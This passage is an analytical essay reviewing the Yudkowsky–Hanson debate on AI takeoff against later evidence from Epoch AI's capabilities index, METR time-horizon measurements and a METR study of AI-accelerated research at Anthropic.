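Cyc's failure counts against typing knowledge in by hand, but the evidence on other ways for machines to get knowledge is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any person without studying any human games. Yudkowsky said this looked much more like his view than Hanson's, since the program had discarded centuries of accumulated Go knowledge and improved. Hanson called it very small evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without such content. I think Hanson was right about this case, because few other tasks let a program practice against itself millions of times with complete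 rules and a clear result. DeepMind's later program for the video game *StarCraft II* needed human games to get started.

Language models are better evidence because they can do many different things. They use one fairly simple method for all of them, which counts against Hanson's view that each skill needs many insights of its own. But they learn from a large share of everything people have written, which is far more content than Lenat ever collected.

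Yudkowsky claims credit for the first point. He has said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, should not have existed if Hanson were right. He recalls telling Hanson that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the published debate and couldn't find that argument. Yudkowsky does claim there that a human-level AI could work in many fields, but that isn't a prediction that a simple network would be enough.

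### Did one project pull away?

The research group Epoch AI publishes data for testing this. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Cunningham and colleagues used, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-curve that relates a model's expected score to its level on the index. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

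OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. After that, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks and none longer than 98 days. Epoch AI treats any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so some of these leads were ties.

Counting models also makes the race look more even than it was. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead on 12 September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took it on 9 June 2026. OpenAI led for all but 39 of the 635 days between, losing the lead twice to Google. Still, its rivals stayed close enough to overtake it with a single release.

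From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. The lag is six months if catching up means scoring higher, not just coming within the margin of error. Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release all their best systems. It estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

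These are short leads, as Hanson expected. He also predicted that AI designs would converge, which would make improvements easier to share. Nearly all leading systems now use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. An improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. Yudkowsky had expected designs to stay too different for developers to use each other's improvements.

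But several replies to 1a3orn object that trained models still can't simply swap what they know. Averaging the learned numbers of two networks can combine their skills, but usually only if the networks shared a starting point and early training. Otherwise developers train one model on another's output or start again. So far, ideas have spread quickly because people move, publish and copy, while learned knowledge has been much harder to transfer directly, as Yudkowsky predicted.

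A lead of a few months would matter more if research sped up. In the *AI 2027* scenario, algorithms improve 25 times faster than usual in August 2027. At that speed, a four-month lead would amount to more than eight years of ordinary progress.

### Was progress abrupt or continuous?

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best ECI score has since risen at a nearly constant rate of 14 points a year. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

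The change in speed came with a small jump in scores. The first reasoning model to take the lead, o1-mini, scored 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had set the previous record 12 weeks earlier. At the old rate, a gain of that size would have taken about 13 months. AI Impacts' list of historical jumps includes only those equal to at least a century of progress at the previous rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in Epoch's capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's measure by 40% that October.

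To measure an AI model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. It estimated this time horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested three years after GPT-4 came out. The increase is at least eight doublings. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year.

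The longest values are also the least certain. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and its title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress continued to be exponential on some of the work that a computer can check, but that models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

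Time horizons also depend on how difficulty increases with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the related point that a shared measurement flaw could explain why the ECI and METR's horizons both sped up in 2024.

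The ECI's straight line could still reflect exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues put each doubling of efficiency at 4.5 points, so a rise of 14 points a year would equal about three doublings a year.

Other evidence suggests that the tests overstate AI's abilities. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where AI could handle only much shorter tasks. OpenAI's horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Real projects are messier than benchmarks, so this is a serious objection to using horizons to forecast what AI can do at work.

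None of these measures shows the sudden leap from near-uselessness to overwhelming power that Yudkowsky thought possible. Progress sped up at least once, probably because of reasoning models, and otherwise has been fairly smooth. That fits Christiano's and Kurzweil's expectations better.

### Who won the debate?

1a3orn concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, but that someone who gives Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw. 1a3orn also gives Hanson some credit for relying on established economic ideas.

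The replies are divided. One reader went back to the debate and thought Yudkowsky did better, despite his dismissal of large, simple neural networks. Another would postpone judgement on most questions, because both men were describing a world that hadn't arrived by 2023. A third suggests that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. That seems a little harsh for the claims about Cyc and computing power, which were clear enough to be proved wrong.

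Yudkowsky has said that his predictions held up better than Hanson's. In September 2021 he also conceded that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. He takes this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his forecasts. That is fair with regard to how general the systems became, but they became general through scale, which he had expected to matter least.

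### Predictions about a stage not yet reached

Most of the argument was about what happens once AI does nearly all the work of improving AI, and no developer claims to have reached that point. The best evidence on progress toward it comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked with the company's internal data from August to October, including results from unreleased models.

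METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

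Caution is warranted, partly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that argument harder to defend.

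If METR is right, Christiano's prediction that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it has held up. A doubled pace is neither "flat" nor "FOOM", so it would also count somewhat against Yudkowsky's expectation that a self-improving system would almost always be one or the other. But Yudkowsky allowed for a narrow range in between, and one measurement can't show whether AI is passing through it quickly or will stay there for years.

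The economic predictions have barely been tested. World output still takes about 25 years to double, whereas Christiano's test is a doubling in four years, and in Hanson's next growth mode output would double in months or less.
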